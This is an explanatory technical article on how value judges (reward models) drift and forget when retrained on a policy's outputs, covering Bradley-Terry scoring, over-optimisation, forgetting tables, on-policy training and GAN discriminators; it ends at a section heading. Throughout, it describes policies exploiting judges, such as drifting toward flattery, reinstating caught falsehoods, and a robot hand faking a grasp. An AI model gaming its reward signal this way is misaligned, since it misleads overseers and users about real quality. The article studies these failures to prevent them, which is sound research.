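# Drift and forgetting in value judges retrained on a policy's own outputs

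## What is a value judge, and why is it retrained on the policy's outputs?

A value judge is a model that scores the outputs of another model, called the policy, by how far people would approve of them, ideally after informed reflection. Developers use a judge to train a policy on tasks that no program can check, such as giving advice. The policy writes answers, the judge scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it became widely known with ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as now one part of a longer sequence that also includes training on demonstrations and on problems with verifiable answers.

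Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether to put her savings into her brother's restaurant. One answer praises her loyalty and says yes. Another asks what she would do if she lost the money and tells her what to look for in the restaurant's accounts. She may well pick the first answer when she sees both side by side. A month later, after reading the accounts and talking to the landlord, she may be glad of the second. A perfect judge would predict her later opinion.

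Real judges only approximate reflective approval. Their training labels are mostly quick choices by annotators, and there are never enough of them. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls the theoretical gold standard the "oracular reward" and observes that, when feedback is scarce, a learned judge gives inaccurate scores to inputs absent from its training data. There are therefore two gaps, one between reflective approval and the annotator's choice, and another between that choice and the judge's score. Retraining on the policy's outputs can narrow the second gap but leaves the first unchanged.

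### From comparisons to scores

People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note in a statistical survey. The usual label is therefore a choice between two outputs for the same prompt. A reward model is a judge that learns from such choices to give each output a single number. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

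$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of the two outputs, and the left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers A. If the cautious answer scores 2.0 and the warm one 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the formula gives $1/(1 + e^{-1.5})$, or about 0.82. The judge therefore predicts that about 82 people in 100 would choose the cautious answer. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores.

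During training, the judge's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the annotator's actual choice. In this example the penalty is 0.20 if the annotator picked the cautious answer and 1.70 if she picked the warm one, so a surprising label changes the judge's parameters much more. The penalty doesn't cover outputs that nobody compared, so the judge scores those by extrapolating from the outputs it was trained on.

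### Over-optimisation and KL divergence

That extrapolation can cause problems. If warm answers in the early samples also tended to contain better advice, the judge could come to reward warmth itself, and a policy trained to score highly would drift towards flattery. Flattery would then be an exploit, a kind of output that the judge scores well above its true worth. Over-optimisation occurs when developers train the policy against the judge for so long that true quality falls while the judge's score keeps rising. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes an early demonstration, in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model for an Atari game and trained a new agent against it. The reward model's score rose while the real game score plummeted.

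To say how far a policy has travelled, researchers use the KL divergence between the current policy $\pi$ and its starting point $\pi_0$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

This is the average, over the current policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each output has become. A policy that has not changed scores zero. If a policy now gives only the sort of answer it used to give one time in a hundred, and the proportions among those answers are unchanged, it scores $\log 100$, about 4.6.

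Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect without paying for fresh human labels at every step. They let a reward model of 6 billion parameters, the gold reward model, stand in for human judgement, and used it to label 100,000 comparisons. On these they trained smaller judges, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised policies against the small judges while recording the gold score. It rose at first and later fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

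$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ reflects the early gain and $\beta$ how quickly the judge's errors eat into it. Larger judges had smaller values of $\beta$. Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall mainly to the judge failing on outputs unlike its training data. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), researchers have since found the same inverted U in methods that optimise a policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model.

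A common precaution is to subtract from the judge's score a multiple of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty worked much like stopping training early. The gold score at any given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. This suggests that a penalty keeps the policy near the region where the judge is reliable, but that moving further without losing quality requires a better judge.

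### One round, step by step

Developers get one by repeating a cycle, here called a round.

1. They give the current policy a set of prompts and collect two or more answers to each, including, say, two new answers to the question about the restaurant.
2. Annotators read each pair and choose the better answer.
3. The developers retrain the judge on these comparisons.
4. They train the policy against the new judge, and stop when the score levels off or other checks look worrying. The resulting policy supplies the samples for the next round.

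Step 3 can be done with or without replay, which means keeping comparisons from earlier rounds in the training data. The judge can also start from either its previous weights or a fresh copy of a language model. Published accounts mostly describe the cautious option, which is to use replay and start from a fresh copy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), for instance, trained the reward model once before policy training and 19 more times during it. Each time, the reward model started from the original language model with a new random output layer and made one pass through all the labels collected so far.

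### Why early labels stop being enough

The 2019 researchers gave the same reason for retraining that developers give today. A judge trained on the starting policy's samples has to grade those of a very different policy, and it may be less accurate on them. New labels mattered for their summarisation task, where the policy had a lot to learn, but not for simpler changes of style. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that parameters estimated on the starting policy's outputs are statistically inconsistent estimates for the later policy, so more labels from the old source would not eliminate the error. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) found reward models more sensitive to unfamiliar responses, which policy training produces, than to unfamiliar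 prompts.

By 2022, the AI company Anthropic was training new judges roughly every week. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that the company's judges became less reliable at high scores. The researchers split their human comparisons in half, trained a judge on each half and optimised a policy against one of the judges. The two judges agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for optimisation gave higher scores. The researchers attributed this to a lack of high-scoring examples, so they had annotators compare the best current policies, mixed the new comparisons with the old, and trained a new judge each time. To check that the benefit did not come simply from having more data, they compared two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each, one from early models only and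 one drawn evenly from early, intermediate and recent models. Annotators clearly preferred the policy trained using the mixed dataset.

Meta's developers also collected human comparisons weekly for their 2023 chat model, eventually more than a million. *Llama 2* (2023) warns that a reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly without samples from the latest policy, so they gathered new comparisons before each tuning iteration. They also kept public datasets in the mixture because they saw no harm from them and hoped the data would make the judge harder to exploit.

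*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and measures how the judge's accuracy decays. The main judge predicts which reply annotators will find more engaging. That is quite different from what a user would approve of on reflection, but the judge works the same way. A judge trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5 per cent of that month's comparisons from existing conversations, but on only 55.8 to 57.5 per cent in the October, November and December batches. Guessing would give 50 per cent. On comparisons from live chats, its agreement fell from 60.8 per cent to between 50.0 and 51.3. Prompts changed between batches along with the policy, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to changes in the policy. The judge trained on everything up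 to December scored 74.2 per cent on both the September and December comparisons from existing conversations.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a trade-off in how often to relabel. If developers relabel too often, they waste information in the labels they have, and if they wait too long, the policy reaches regions where the judge is unreliable. Nie and colleagues seem to have over-optimised their twelfth version. Their judge rated it above its predecessor on 70.7 per cent of prompts from user traffic but only 43.7 per cent of those from internal traffic, and in live tests the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9 per cent. They now treat a win rate above 65 per cent as a warning.

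The formula from Gao and colleagues gives a rough idea of what retraining can buy. If developers cover the same distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new judge for each, the final gold score becomes

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

which is higher than the single-round score by $\beta d \log k$. The derivation takes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to be the same in every round. It assumes, in other words, that each new judge is as robust around the current policy as the last one was, and the formula must in any case fail once the rounds become very short. Gao and colleagues left the assumption for others to test.

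### What can go wrong with the judge

There are three separate reasons to doubt that assumption, and each of them can operate even if every label is right.

Forgetting is a loss of accuracy, through later training, on outputs the judge once graded correctly. Suppose annotators catch the flattering answers about the restaurant in round 1, the new judge scores flattery lower, and the policy stops producing it. By round 6 the samples contain no flattery, and a judge trained only on that round's comparisons may go back to scoring it highly. Neural networks in general are prone to such losses, which are called catastrophic forgetting. *Llama 2* reports a similar loss in the policy. The third version of the model, trained only on samples from the second, was worse at rhyming than earlier versions. The paper reports that bringing back the best samples from all previous versions dealt with the problem,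 but it gives no figures.

A judge's coverage is the range of outputs that its training data let it grade accurately. Coverage can shrink even if the judge forgets nothing, because policy training tends to make answers more alike. If every sampled answer to the woman's question becomes a careful list of considerations, annotators never compare a blunt refusal with a worked-out budget, and the judge's grades for both are guesses. Bai and colleagues worried about this loss of variety and collected comparisons from several versions of the policy at once. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that errors in the judge also become harder to correct when the policy stops producing alternatives.

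A judge fitted to the policy's quirks relies on cues that track quality only in that policy's outputs. For example, if the policy's better answers happen to open with a question, a judge that rewards opening questions will do well on fresh samples from the same policy, and its faults will show only on answers from another model or a person. Part of this dependence comes from reducing preferences to one number per output. According to *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a reward model depends on the distribution of outputs behind its training data even in an idealised setting, whereas a model that takes both answers as input and predicts which will be preferred does not. With limited data, both kinds of model can depend on that distribution.

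Wrong labels are a different problem. If annotators prefer the flattering answer, a judge that learns to reward flattery fits its labels correctly, and further rounds with the same annotators will only reinforce the error. Replay would not help, because the stored labels contain the same mistake. Gao and colleagues set this source of error aside in their experiments, but mention the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

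Judge drift is any change in a judge's verdicts on fixed outputs from one round to the next, and some drift is an improvement. For example, developers want a judge to start marking down flattery after annotators have caught it. Nie and colleagues found their model answering Hindi speakers in English, partly because the judge favoured English replies to Hindi prompts. They collected extra comparisons to remove that bias and also corrected the policy's own training data, after which the failure rate dropped from 75 to 1.5 per cent. To tell a correction from damage, developers need a fixed set of outputs with labels they trust. They also need to compare rankings rather than raw scores, because two judges' scores can differ by any constant on every answer to a prompt while the judges still agree on which answer is best.

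## How does retraining make a judge forget?

Retraining changes a judge's parameters to reduce its penalty on the current comparisons. Those parameters also determine its verdicts on every other kind of output, including flattery that annotators caught several rounds ago and that no longer appears in the comparisons.

A little notation makes this exact. Write $L_{\text{now}}$ for the penalty on the current comparisons and $\eta$ for the size of a training step. After one small step, the score of an old output $a$ changes by roughly

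$$\Delta r(a) \approx -\eta \,\nabla r(a) \cdot \nabla L_{\text{now}}$$

Here $\nabla r(a)$ lists how strongly each parameter affects the score of $a$, and $\nabla L_{\text{now}}$ lists how strongly each one affects the current penalty. The score of $a$ changes whenever the dot product of the two lists is not zero, and the formula does not depend on whether the old score was right.

### The addition experiment

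McCloskey and Cohen reported the effect in 1989, after training a small neural network on arithmetic. They first trained it on 17 sums containing a one (1+1 to 9+1 and 1+2 to 1+9) until it got them all right, then on 17 sums containing a two. Within five passes through the new sums, its accuracy on the old ones fell from 100 per cent to 20. After five more passes it was 1 per cent, and by the fifteenth the network got none of them right. Even the answers to 1+2 and 2+1, which were in both sets, got worse at first. McCloskey and Cohen tried more hidden units, different learning rates and extra practice on the old sums, but none of these solved the problem satisfactorily. Mixing old and new sums from the start avoided it.

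Neural networks forget more abruptly than people do. In an older experiment, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, then learned new adjectives for the same syllables, and lost the old pairs only gradually. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, traces the difference to the network's single set of shared weights, which also lets it generalise to examples it hasn't seen. On his account, forgetting results largely from overlap between the network's internal representations of old and new material. The hardest case is a new input that closely resembles an old one but needs a very different answer. Value judges get such inputs all the time, because a flattering lie and a kind, truthful answer can share most of their wording.

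Two findings in French's review suggest that a modern judge should forget less than the 1989 network did. In the first, interference disappeared when researchers pretrained a network on a random sample from a domain with regular structure. Today's judges start from language models trained on enormous amounts of text, so a fall from 100 per cent to nothing would be surprising. The second is that a network that seems to have lost everything can often relearn it very quickly, although later work found cases where the loss went deeper. Quick relearning helps a judge less, because it can begin only when annotators see the exploit again, after the policy has already gone back to producing it.

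### A judge with two weights

A judge with only two parameters is enough to show the process. Suppose it scores an answer as $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, where $x_1$ measures warmth and $x_2$ is 1 if the answer contains a false reassurance and 0 otherwise. The woman with savings to invest could get a flattering answer that falsely says her money will be perfectly safe with her brother, with features (2, 1), or a warm, accurate answer, with features (1, 0). Annotators give the false answer a target of −1 and the accurate answer a target of +1. The judge learns from these targets by squared error rather than from comparisons, which keeps the arithmetic short.

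Both weights start at zero, and the policy begins with the falsehood. Training on that answer alone changes the weights in proportion to its features until its score reaches −1, which gives weights of (−0.4, −0.2). The accurate answer now scores −0.4, so the policy switches to it. In the next round, the developers train the judge only on the accurate answer. That answer lacks the second feature, so only the first weight changes, from −0.4 to 1. The judge now makes no error on its training data, but it scores the falsehood at 2 × 1 − 0.2 = 1.8, higher than the accurate answer's score of 1.

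If the policy always produces the higher-scoring answer, and the developers always train the judge on that answer alone, the rounds go like this:

| Round | Judge trained on | Weights afterwards | Score of falsehood | Score of accurate answer | Policy's next output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | falsehood | (−0.4, −0.2) | −1 | −0.4 | accurate answer |
| 2 | accurate answer | (1, −0.2) | 1.8 | 1 | falsehood |
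| 3 | falsehood | (−0.12, −0.76) | −1 | −0.12 | accurate answer |
| 4 | accurate answer | (1, −0.76) | 1.24 | 1 | falsehood |
| 5 | falsehood | (0.104, −1.208) | −1 | 0.104 | accurate answer |
| 6 | accurate answer | (1, −1.208) | 0.792 | 1 | accurate answer |

The falsehood returns after rounds 2 and 4 but not after later rounds. The cycle ends because only training on the falsehood changes the second weight. Training on the accurate answer therefore leaves part of each correction in place, and each pair of rounds reduces the gap between the falsehood's score and its target by a fifth.

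But once the policy settles on the accurate answer, annotators see no more false ones, so the judge's score for the false answer stays at 0.792, well above the correct −1. A slightly warmer false answer, with features (2.3, 1), would score about 1.09 and beat the accurate one. Training on both answers at once gives weights of (1, −3), which fit both targets exactly.

The damage depends on how much the two answers overlap. Fitting a new answer $b$ exactly changes the score of an old answer $a$ by

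$$\text{error on } b \times \frac{x_a \cdot x_b}{x_b \cdot x_b}$$

In round 2 the judge's error on the accurate answer was 1.4 and the overlap was 2, so the falsehood's score rose by 2.8. If the two answers had shared no features, the falsehood's score would not have changed. French describes early remedies that reduced the overlap inside the network by having fewer units respond to each input. These remedies reduced forgetting, but the networks generalised less well to new examples. A judge needs some overlap to apply what it learned about flattery on one prompt to flattery on another.

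Starting each round from a fresh copy of the judge does not help if the training data are still only the latest samples. A judge that starts at zero and is trained only on the accurate answer ends with weights of (1, 0) and gives the falsehood a score of 2, slightly worse than the 1.8 above. This judge has not technically forgotten anything, because it was never trained on the falsehood, but the policy can still exploit it.

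Real reward models learn from comparisons, so the details differ. For example, the well-trained judge with weights (1, −3) might be retrained only on comparisons between a warm, accurate answer and a cold, accurate one with features (0, 0), where annotators always prefer the warm one. The Bradley-Terry penalty keeps falling as the weight on warmth rises, but never reaches zero. Once that weight passes 3, the falsehood outscores the warm, accurate answer. By then the judge gives the warm answers in its training data a 95 per cent chance of being chosen, so it appears to be performing very well.

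If annotators disagreed and chose the warm answer only 90 per cent of the time, the weight would settle near 2.2 and the falsehood would stay in second place. Stopping training early would have a similar effect. In this example, forgetting happens when the new comparisons are easy and one-sided and training on them continues for a long time.

### Overwriting and lack of capacity

The two-weight judge could have kept both lessons, since the weights (1, −3) fit them exactly. It lost one because its training data came in the wrong order. Losing a lesson this way is called overwriting. A judge can also fail because no setting of its parameters would grade both kinds of output correctly.

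Without the second feature, the judge can score answers only by warmth. The falsehood has a warmth of 2 and should score −1, while the accurate answer has a warmth of 1 and should score +1. No single weight produces both scores, so training on both answers at once gives the best compromise, a weight of −0.2. The falsehood then scores −0.4 and the accurate answer −0.2. Their order happens to be right, but an answer with no warmth scores 0, higher than both. More rounds, or better-mixed rounds, would not fix this judge without another feature.

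Developers can tell overwriting from a lack of capacity by training a fresh judge of the same size on all the comparisons together. If it grades old and new outputs well, the retrained judge had enough capacity and forgot because new training overwrote what it had learned. McCloskey and Cohen's network passed a similar test by learning old and new material together. So did the last of the Meta judges that Nie and colleagues tested, at least over four months of data. Replay and penalties on changing important weights are remedies for overwriting, but neither increases a judge's capacity.

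### A table for measuring forgetting

To measure forgetting, developers need to set aside some labelled comparisons from every round and never train on them. They can then test each new judge on all the sets. Let $a(i,j)$ be the accuracy of the judge after round $i$ on outputs from round $j$. The judge's forgetting of round $j$ is its best earlier accuracy on those outputs minus its present accuracy:

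$$F(i,j) = \max_{k<i} a(k,j) - a(i,j)$$

The figures in this table are invented to show how it works:

| Judge after round | Round 1 outputs | Round 2 outputs | Round 3 outputs | Round 4 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 64% | 60% | 58% |
| 2 | 74% | 77% | 66% | 61% |
| 3 | 66% | 79% | 76% | 65% |
| 4 | 69% | 72% | 74% | 77% |

On the diagonal, each judge grades outputs from its own round. Accuracy there stays between 76 and 78 per cent, so developers who checked only fresh samples would see nothing wrong. The entries above the diagonal show how poorly an old judge grades a later policy's outputs, which is the usual reason for retraining. The entries below the diagonal show forgetting, with accuracy after round 4 down 9 points on outputs from round 1, 7 on those from round 2 and 2 on those from round 3, an average of 6.

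Comparing figures down a column is safer than comparing them along a row. A set's difficulty depends on how alike its answers are and how often annotators disagree about them, so 78 per cent on one round and 77 on another may not mean similar skill. Even within a column, small differences are uncertain. With 500 comparisons in a set, an accuracy of about 75 per cent has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so the 2-point loss on round 3 could be chance. Measuring loss from the best of several earlier scores also tends to exaggerate it, because the best score is often partly luck. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures forgetting in policies more simply, as performance immediately after learning a task minus performance now. For round 2 in the table, this gives a loss of 5 points instead of 7.

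A judge can also completely reverse one of its preferences while its average score barely changes. If flattery appears in only 2 per cent of the round 1 comparisons, a judge could go from always marking it down to always preferring it and lose just 2 points in that column. Each known exploit therefore needs its own column.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, filled in roughly a two-by-two version of this table. They sorted nine language models into a weaker, mostly older group and a stronger, mostly newer one. The weaker models solved 17 to 26 per cent of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and the stronger ones 42 to 50 per cent. The researchers trained judges of 8 to 24 billion parameters to pick the correct answer from a pair, one correct and one incorrect, written by the same model.

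On the mathematics problems, every judge trained on the weaker models' answers was less accurate on the stronger models' answers. But judges trained on the stronger models' answers graded the weaker models' answers about as well as judges trained on the weaker models' answers, and sometimes better. Judges trained first on the weaker models' answers and then on the stronger models' had more balanced accuracy than judges trained on either set alone.

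This suggests that a judge can keep its verdicts on old cases after its training data changes if the same rule decides both old and new cases. Here the rule was whether the final answer was correct. But nobody had trained the models to fool the judges, so the older answers contained no exploits for a judge to forget.

### Does on-policy data protect a judge?

Several recent experiments suggest that forgetting may be less of a danger than the addition experiment implies. In these experiments, language models forgot much less when trained on their own fresh outputs, called on-policy data. Judge retraining also uses fresh outputs from the policy, so it might seem to have the same protection.

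In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) ran one of the most careful of these comparisons. They trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each on one target task: following instructions, answering general-knowledge questions, or solving puzzles in which the model combines given numbers to reach a specified result. They measured the gain in accuracy on the target task and the average drop across the other tasks, a mathematics test and two safety tests.

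One group of models was trained with supervised fine-tuning, learning to reproduce correct answers from a much larger model. Another group was trained with reinforcement learning, in which each model wrote five answers to a prompt, a program marked them right or wrong, and the algorithm made the better ones more likely. The table gives the results for the two larger models in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

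| Model | Target task | Supervised: gain / drop | Reinforcement learning: gain / drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | general knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | number puzzles | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | general knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
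| Qwen 2.5 7B | number puzzles | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Chen and colleagues then looked for the cause. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models learning to follow instructions. A simpler reinforcement learning algorithm produced smaller gains but similarly low forgetting in most cases. The important factor was how recently the model had written its training data. Supervised training on answers the model had written before training began still caused severe forgetting, but training on new answers it wrote at the start of each pass caused little or none.

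One proposed explanation for why supervised training causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning is that it has to raise the probability of answers the model rarely gives, and can take that probability from the model's old behaviour. Reinforcement learning shifts probability among answers the model already produces. In the accompanying simulation, two bell curves represented old knowledge and the new task. Supervised training reduced the model's overlap with the old curve by 0.12, while reinforcement learning left that curve largely intact. When the model started with a single curve, however, reinforcement learning lost more overlap than supervised training (0.70 against 0.64). Its advantage also weakened when the new task was far from anything the model already did.

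Other work supports the main finding but disagrees about its cause and its limits. *RL's Razor* (2025) trained dozens of models with each method to compare them at equal performance on the new task. It also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, and it identifies the KL divergence from the starting model as a predictor of forgetting. Chen and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.52), and some of their models diverged further from the starting model but forgot less.

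Luo and colleagues tested models that read both images and text on a sequence of five recent tasks, including navigation and financial charts, and found substantial forgetting even with reinforcement learning. They argue that some earlier tests were too easy because their datasets were released years before the models, which may already have seen related material. They also note that the usual KL penalty is computed on prompts from the current task, whereas forgetting is a change in behaviour on prompts from earlier tasks.

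Even if the finding holds for policies, it may not hold for judges. Data is on-policy only for the model that generated it. When a judge is trained on a policy's answers labeled by an annotator, both the answers and the labels come from outside the judge, so the data is not on-policy for the judge. An ordinary reward model outputs a number rather than text that can be sampled, and it learns from labels by supervised training. It is therefore more like the supervised models in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, although the analogy is loose because those models were learning to write.

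Training on the policy's own samples can make a judge forget, even though it can help the policy remember. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes language models trained by reinforcement learning on one domain after another, says these models resist forgetting partly because they keep producing old behaviours as long as those behaviours earn reward. The exploits a judge has learned to catch no longer earn reward, so they drop out of the policy's fresh samples. *Nemotron-Cascade* also warns that models may still forget when a new reward conflicts sharply with an old one on similar prompts. A judge faces much the same conflict when it has to learn to mark down a lie told warmly but approve a truth told warmly.

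Some judges are language models that read two answers, write out their reasoning and then give a verdict. Developers can train them by reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct verdict. These judges then learn from reasoning they wrote themselves, which is on-policy data, so the result from Chen and colleagues might apply to them. Singh and colleagues cite several such judges but instead trained their own with supervised fine-tuning, with a method that learns from pairs of good and bad verdicts, and with a combination of the two.

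There appears to be no published test of whether judges trained by reinforcement learning forget old exploits less than other judges do after several rounds of retraining. The nearest evidence comes from models that predict what will happen next in an environment. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) found that these models forgot less on nearly all benchmarks after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. Like judges, they assess something outside themselves, but no policy was learning to exploit their mistakes.

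Such a judge might well keep more of its general skill at reasoning about answers. But it would still train only on the current policy's answers, and an ordinary KL penalty would restrain its verdicts only on those. Its verdicts on the flattery from round 1 could change without affecting the penalty or the reward.

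## Do other systems forget when trained against a changing opponent?

A policy changes in response to its judge, and the judge then has to train on the policy's new outputs. Researchers have studied this arrangement for longer in image generation and in games, where labels cost nothing and a system can go through many thousands of updates, and they have found forgetting in both.

### Generative adversarial networks

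A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks with opposed objectives. The generator turns random numbers into images. The discriminator receives a mixture of real and generated images and gives each one a score $D$ between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the image is real. Training alternates between the two. Each update to the discriminator increases

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{fake}}[\log(1 - D(x))]$$

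and each update to the generator decreases it. A fake with a score of 0.1 contributes about −0.11 to the second term, while a fake with a score of 0.9 contributes −2.30, so convincing fakes change the discriminator most. If the generator reproduced the real images perfectly, the best discriminator could only guess and would give every image 0.5.

A GAN's discriminator is in much the same position as a judge trained without replay. It trains on the same set of real images throughout, but only on the fakes that the generator currently produces. Each generator update then changes the fakes to increase the discriminator's errors. Liang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Network Training Is a Continual Learning Problem*, point out that ordinary classifier training assumes examples from one unchanging distribution. A discriminator instead gets a sequence of tasks, separating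 real images from the fakes of step 1, then from those of step 2, and so on. Most GAN training discards old fakes because storing them all can be impractical.

In a standard toy problem, the real data are points in eight clusters arranged in a ring, and the generator should learn to produce points in all eight. Often it produces points near only one, a failure called mode collapse. The discriminator learns to score that cluster as fake, and the generator moves to a neighbouring cluster. In one run that Liang and colleagues plotted, the generator moved clockwise around the ring until it returned to its first cluster, and the discriminator accepted those points again.

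### How much does a discriminator forget?

To measure forgetting directly, Liang and colleagues trained a GAN on images of handwritten digits and saved a set of 70,000 fakes after every 50 generator updates. They then reset the discriminator and trained it to convergence on each set in order, leaving out the fakes from earlier sets. After each stage, they tested whether it still recognised held-out fakes from earlier sets. Its accuracy on the previous set dropped steeply as soon as it had trained on the next. The paper graphs the drop but gives no percentages.

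They repeated the test with elastic weight consolidation, a method that penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. For two tasks, the penalty is

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is the value of weight $i$ at the end of the old task, and $\lambda$ sets how important the old task is relative to the new one. $F_i$ is the squared slope of the old task's loss with respect to that weight, which estimates the weight's importance. The penalty for moving a weight with $F_i = 100$ is a hundred times larger than for moving one with $F_i = 1$ by the same amount. The discriminator still forgot with this penalty, but less severely.

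Liang and colleagues acknowledge that GANs do not normally train this way, because a discriminator usually trains for only one or a few steps before the generator changes again. The test is closer to judge retraining, in which developers finish training the judge on one round's comparisons before they update the policy. But the saved fakes came from a generator trained against a different discriminator, so, unlike in judge retraining, no generator could exploit what the new discriminator had forgotten.

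They also added the penalty to full GAN training, where the generator could respond. They gradually reduced the weight of older penalty terms, because early discriminators are usually bad and a permanent penalty might keep later versions close to them. They ran each method ten times on the ring of clusters and computed the Inception score, a rough measure of quality and variety. Real data would score about 7.87. The ordinary GAN averaged 2.8, and the best version with the penalty averaged 7.7. A simpler penalty that protected all network weights equally reached 7.3.

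The gains were smaller on photographs. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures, the penalty reduced a measure of how much generated images differ from real ones from 41.4 to 34.8 for a basic GAN, and from 27.2 to 25.5 for a GAN that already used another stabilising technique. These results are weaker evidence about memory than the digit test, because the penalty also slows the discriminator down, which can steady training for reasons unrelated to memory.

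### Why forgetting and mode collapse go together

Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, independently reached the same view of the discriminator and focused on causes. In their version of the ring problem, the discriminator at step 3,500 classified the generator's fakes from step 3,000 as real. With handwritten digits, they saved some old fakes and scored them repeatedly between steps 10,000 and 200,000. The ordinary discriminator's scores for the same image varied, apparently at random.

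They give two reasons. Each update uses only current fakes, and the features that distinguish those from real images may be useless for distinguishing old fakes. If the same features worked for both, a discriminator could keep recognising old fakes without seeing them again. The judges of mathematics answers that Singh and colleagues trained could use the same criterion throughout, since whether the final answer was correct decided every case.

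Mode collapse makes the second problem worse. When all the fakes lie close together, a discriminator can separate them from most of the real data with a crude rule, such as giving higher scores to points further to the right, without learning what the real data look like. The rule also pushes every fake in the same direction, so they stay bunched together as they move. Thanh-Tung and Tran conclude that collapse and forgetting make each other worse.

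In their one-dimensional example, the only real data point is at 0 and the generator's only output is at 1. The discriminator can score the fake below the real point by using a score that falls steadily from left to right, but this also gives a point at −1 a higher score than the real one. The generator's output therefore moves left and overshoots 0, the discriminator reverses its slope, and the output swings back.

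Thanh-Tung and Tran proved that, for a simple network with one hidden layer, the best discriminator for the current fake alone always slopes in one direction like this. The network could have represented a peak at 0, which would have handled fakes on both sides. When they added one old fake from the other side to the training data, the network learned the peak and the swings became small. The same overwriting occurred in the two-weight judge, and the same remedy worked.

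They doubt that the remedy scales. A line has only two sides, but the number of samples needed to represent a distribution grows exponentially with its dimension, and an image has thousands of dimensions. They prefer to give the discriminator some knowledge that applies to every set of fakes. One method penalises steep changes in the score along the line between a real image and a fake one. The score then peaks at each real image and falls gradually around it, so fakes in any direction score lower. With this penalty, the digit discriminator consistently scored the old fakes below 0.5.

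The severity of forgetting also depended on the data and the type of network. A convolutional network, a design suited to images, forgot less than a simple one when trained on photographs of faces. On the more varied CIFAR-10 pictures, the same design did not converge.

### Keeping the old fakes

Storage was practical in at least one image task. In *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training*, Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues (2016) wanted to train a program to estimate where a person is looking. Computer-generated pictures of eyes come with the correct gaze direction but look artificial, so the researchers trained a network called a refiner to make them more realistic. A discriminator compared the refined pictures with real ones.

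"Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training" uses a fixed-size buffer of refined pictures from earlier in training, in case a discriminator with no memory lets old artefacts return. Half the refined pictures in each discriminator update came from the current refiner and half from the buffer. After each update, new pictures replaced some of the stored ones at random. The labels needed no checking, because a refined picture counts as fake no matter when the refiner made it.

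The researchers then trained a gaze estimator on the refined pictures and tested it on real eyes. Its average error was 7.8 degrees when the discriminator had used the buffer and 12.2 degrees when it had not. Without any refinement the error was 11.2 degrees, so refining the pictures without the buffer made the estimator slightly less accurate. It also left obvious artefacts around the corners of the eyes.

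The difference is large, but it comes from a single comparison, and Shrivastava and colleagues did not test the discriminator on old fakes. Their refiner also had a penalty for changing the original pictures too much, similar in purpose to the KL penalty on a policy, but this did not prevent the artefacts without the buffer.

### Cycling in competitive co-evolution

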